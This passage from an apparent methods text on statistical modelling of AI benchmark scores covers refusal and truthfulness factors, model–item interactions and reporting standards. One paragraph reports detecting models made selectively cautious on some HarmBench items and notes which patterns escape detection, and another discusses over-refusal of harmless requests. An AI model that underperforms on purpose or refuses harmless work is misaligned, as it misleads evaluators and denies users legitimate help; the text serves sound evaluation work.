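A mixed model with a single ability for each AI model can be much more misleading when its items measure different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability on each benchmark for each of the 134 AI models with complete data, then looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but their criteria gave conflicting results for the third.

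AI models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful ones. An average over such benchmarks can rise just because an AI model refuses more requests of every kind. Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation between abilities was only 0.10.

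This is consistent with Bulut's correlation of .995, which compares two ways of weighting items within one coding benchmark. The safety result concerns whether different benchmarks measure a common ability, and a high correlation within one benchmark can't justify combining several into one score.

A mixed model can include several abilities if the evaluator knows which group each item belongs to:

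```
glmer(pass ~ 0 + benchmark + (0 + benchmark | ai_model) + (1 | item),
      data = scores, family = binomial)
```

The term `(0 + benchmark | ai_model)` gives every AI model a separate ability for each benchmark and estimates the correlations between them. Eight benchmarks require 36 variances and correlations, so this is practical only with many AI models. The simpler `(1 | ai_model) + (1 | ai_model:benchmark)` has two variances, but it makes all the correlations equal and doesn't allow negative ones. It would therefore miss the tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

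A single benchmark can also measure more than one ability. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 AI models on 398 HarmBench items of three kinds: direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them. Giving each model a separate ability for each kind of item raised the typical probability that the Rasch form assigned to the actual outcome from about 72% to 77%. The copyright items were the most distinct, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorized it. A smaller gain remained after they removed those items.

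Their results also show why fits need checking. The two-parameter form with one ability predicted much worse than the Rasch form, which is a special case of it. Judging by its AIC, the two-parameter form fitted even its training data worse than the Rasch form fitted the hidden responses. Overfitting can't explain a poor fit to the training data, so the program, which used variational inference, probably failed to find the best parameter values. The comparison between the two Rasch fits is more trustworthy.

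Stewart and colleagues then asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal ability passed the same items. They simulated 5,000 response matrices without developer differences, recorded the largest difference on any item in each matrix, and used the 95th percentile of those values as the threshold. This parametric bootstrap accounts for testing 398 items. Thirteen items exceeded the threshold when each model had one overall ability, but only one did when each model had a separate ability for each kind of item. Most of the apparent developer differences on individual items may therefore have come from combining unlike items in one score. However, the test could have missed real differences because only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models were available.

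### Interactions between AI models and items

AI models with nearly the same total can succeed on different items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, place AI models and items as points on a map and subtract the distance between them from the Rasch logit:

logit P(success) = ability − difficulty − distance

They fitted this to 1,348 AI models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Two AI models in their data had totals 14 apart but disagreed on 2,158 items, or 37%. This isn't strong evidence of an interaction, because under the plain Rasch form, two equally able AI models with those totals would disagree on about 35% of items if item difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits.

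The pattern of successes is better evidence. On a logic task called Web of Lies, one AI model passed all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", while another did the reverse. On held-out responses from 100 AI models, an equation that already accounted for task and correct answer gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 70%. Adding distances to the equation raised this to 72%.

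Luo and colleagues also estimated how much each AI model gained or lost from its preference for certain answers. Removing that contribution moved one of the two AI models with similar totals from rank 396 to 814, and the other from 344 to 97. But these changes depend on the convention that the answer effects average zero over the 41 answer categories, each counted equally. Had they averaged zero over the items instead, every AI model's mean contribution would have been zero and no rank would have changed. In a separate experiment with 17 AI models, a similar adjustment lowered the ranking's correlation with one based on the text of the answers from 0.98 to 0.88. The interactions are useful for diagnosis, but they don't provide a corrected ranking.

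An evaluator can look for such patterns without fitting a map. For each AI model and each group of items, such as those with the same correct answer, the standardized residual is

(observed passes − expected passes) / √(sum of p(1 − p))

The AI model that passed all 122 "Yes" items passed 49% of the Web of Lies items overall. If the fit gave it a 49% chance on each item, the expected number of "Yes" passes would be 60 with a standard deviation of 5.5, so the residual is about 11 standard deviations. Residuals beyond about 3 should be rare if the equation is right. If there are many, the evaluator can add the interaction, here `(1 | ai_model:answer)`, even with a single run per item.

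Residuals can also reveal an AI model that changed its behaviour during part of a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told AI models to be as cautious as possible, either throughout HarmBench or only on certain items. A statistic that measures how improbable a pattern of passes and failures is, given the AI model's ability, flagged 80% to 100% of the selective cases. With two of the three prompts they tried, it flagged only about a fifth of the AI models that were cautious throughout, because their results looked like those of ordinary AI models with a different ability. Bulut's Gemini file would also go undetected, since failing every item fits a very low ability perfectly.

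### What to report

| Element | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Benchmark accuracy, generalized accuracy or success within a stated number of attempts; the population of items |
| Formula | Every fixed and random effect, and any term removed during fitting, with the reason |
| Design table | Numbers of AI models, items, templates, raters and runs per cell; how many levels of each factor are crossed with the others; empty cells and the coding of time-outs |
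| Fitting method | Package version, optimiser, quadrature points or sampler settings, priors, warnings and the result of the second fit |
| Variances | Each component with an interval, including those estimated as zero |
| Raw and fitted rates | Successes and attempts for each AI model beside its fitted rate and interval |
| Item-level data | One row per response, with identifiers for the AI model, item, template, run and rater |

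The design table deserves as much space as the results, because readers need it to judge whether the data can separate effects such as those of Bulut's AI models and scaffolds.

Raw rates let readers see what the mixed model changed. If the AI models are fixed effects and the matrix is complete, the raw and fitted rates on the benchmark should agree, so a gap points to an error. In other designs, the evaluator should be able to trace a large gap to shrinkage, missing cells or an adjustment for raters.

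With item-level data, outsiders can run most of the checks in this section. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should routinely publish such data, and have started OpenEval, a public repository for it. When the items are dangerous or secret, evaluators can publish the outcomes with item codes and withhold the text. Bulut recommends storing each run's reported score, scaffold version and number of allowed attempts with its results.

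The file should also include the date and provider of each response, because a model name may not always refer to the same system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one AI model through the same service two months apart and found that its scores had changed on 34% of TruthfulQA items, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation between repeated runs.
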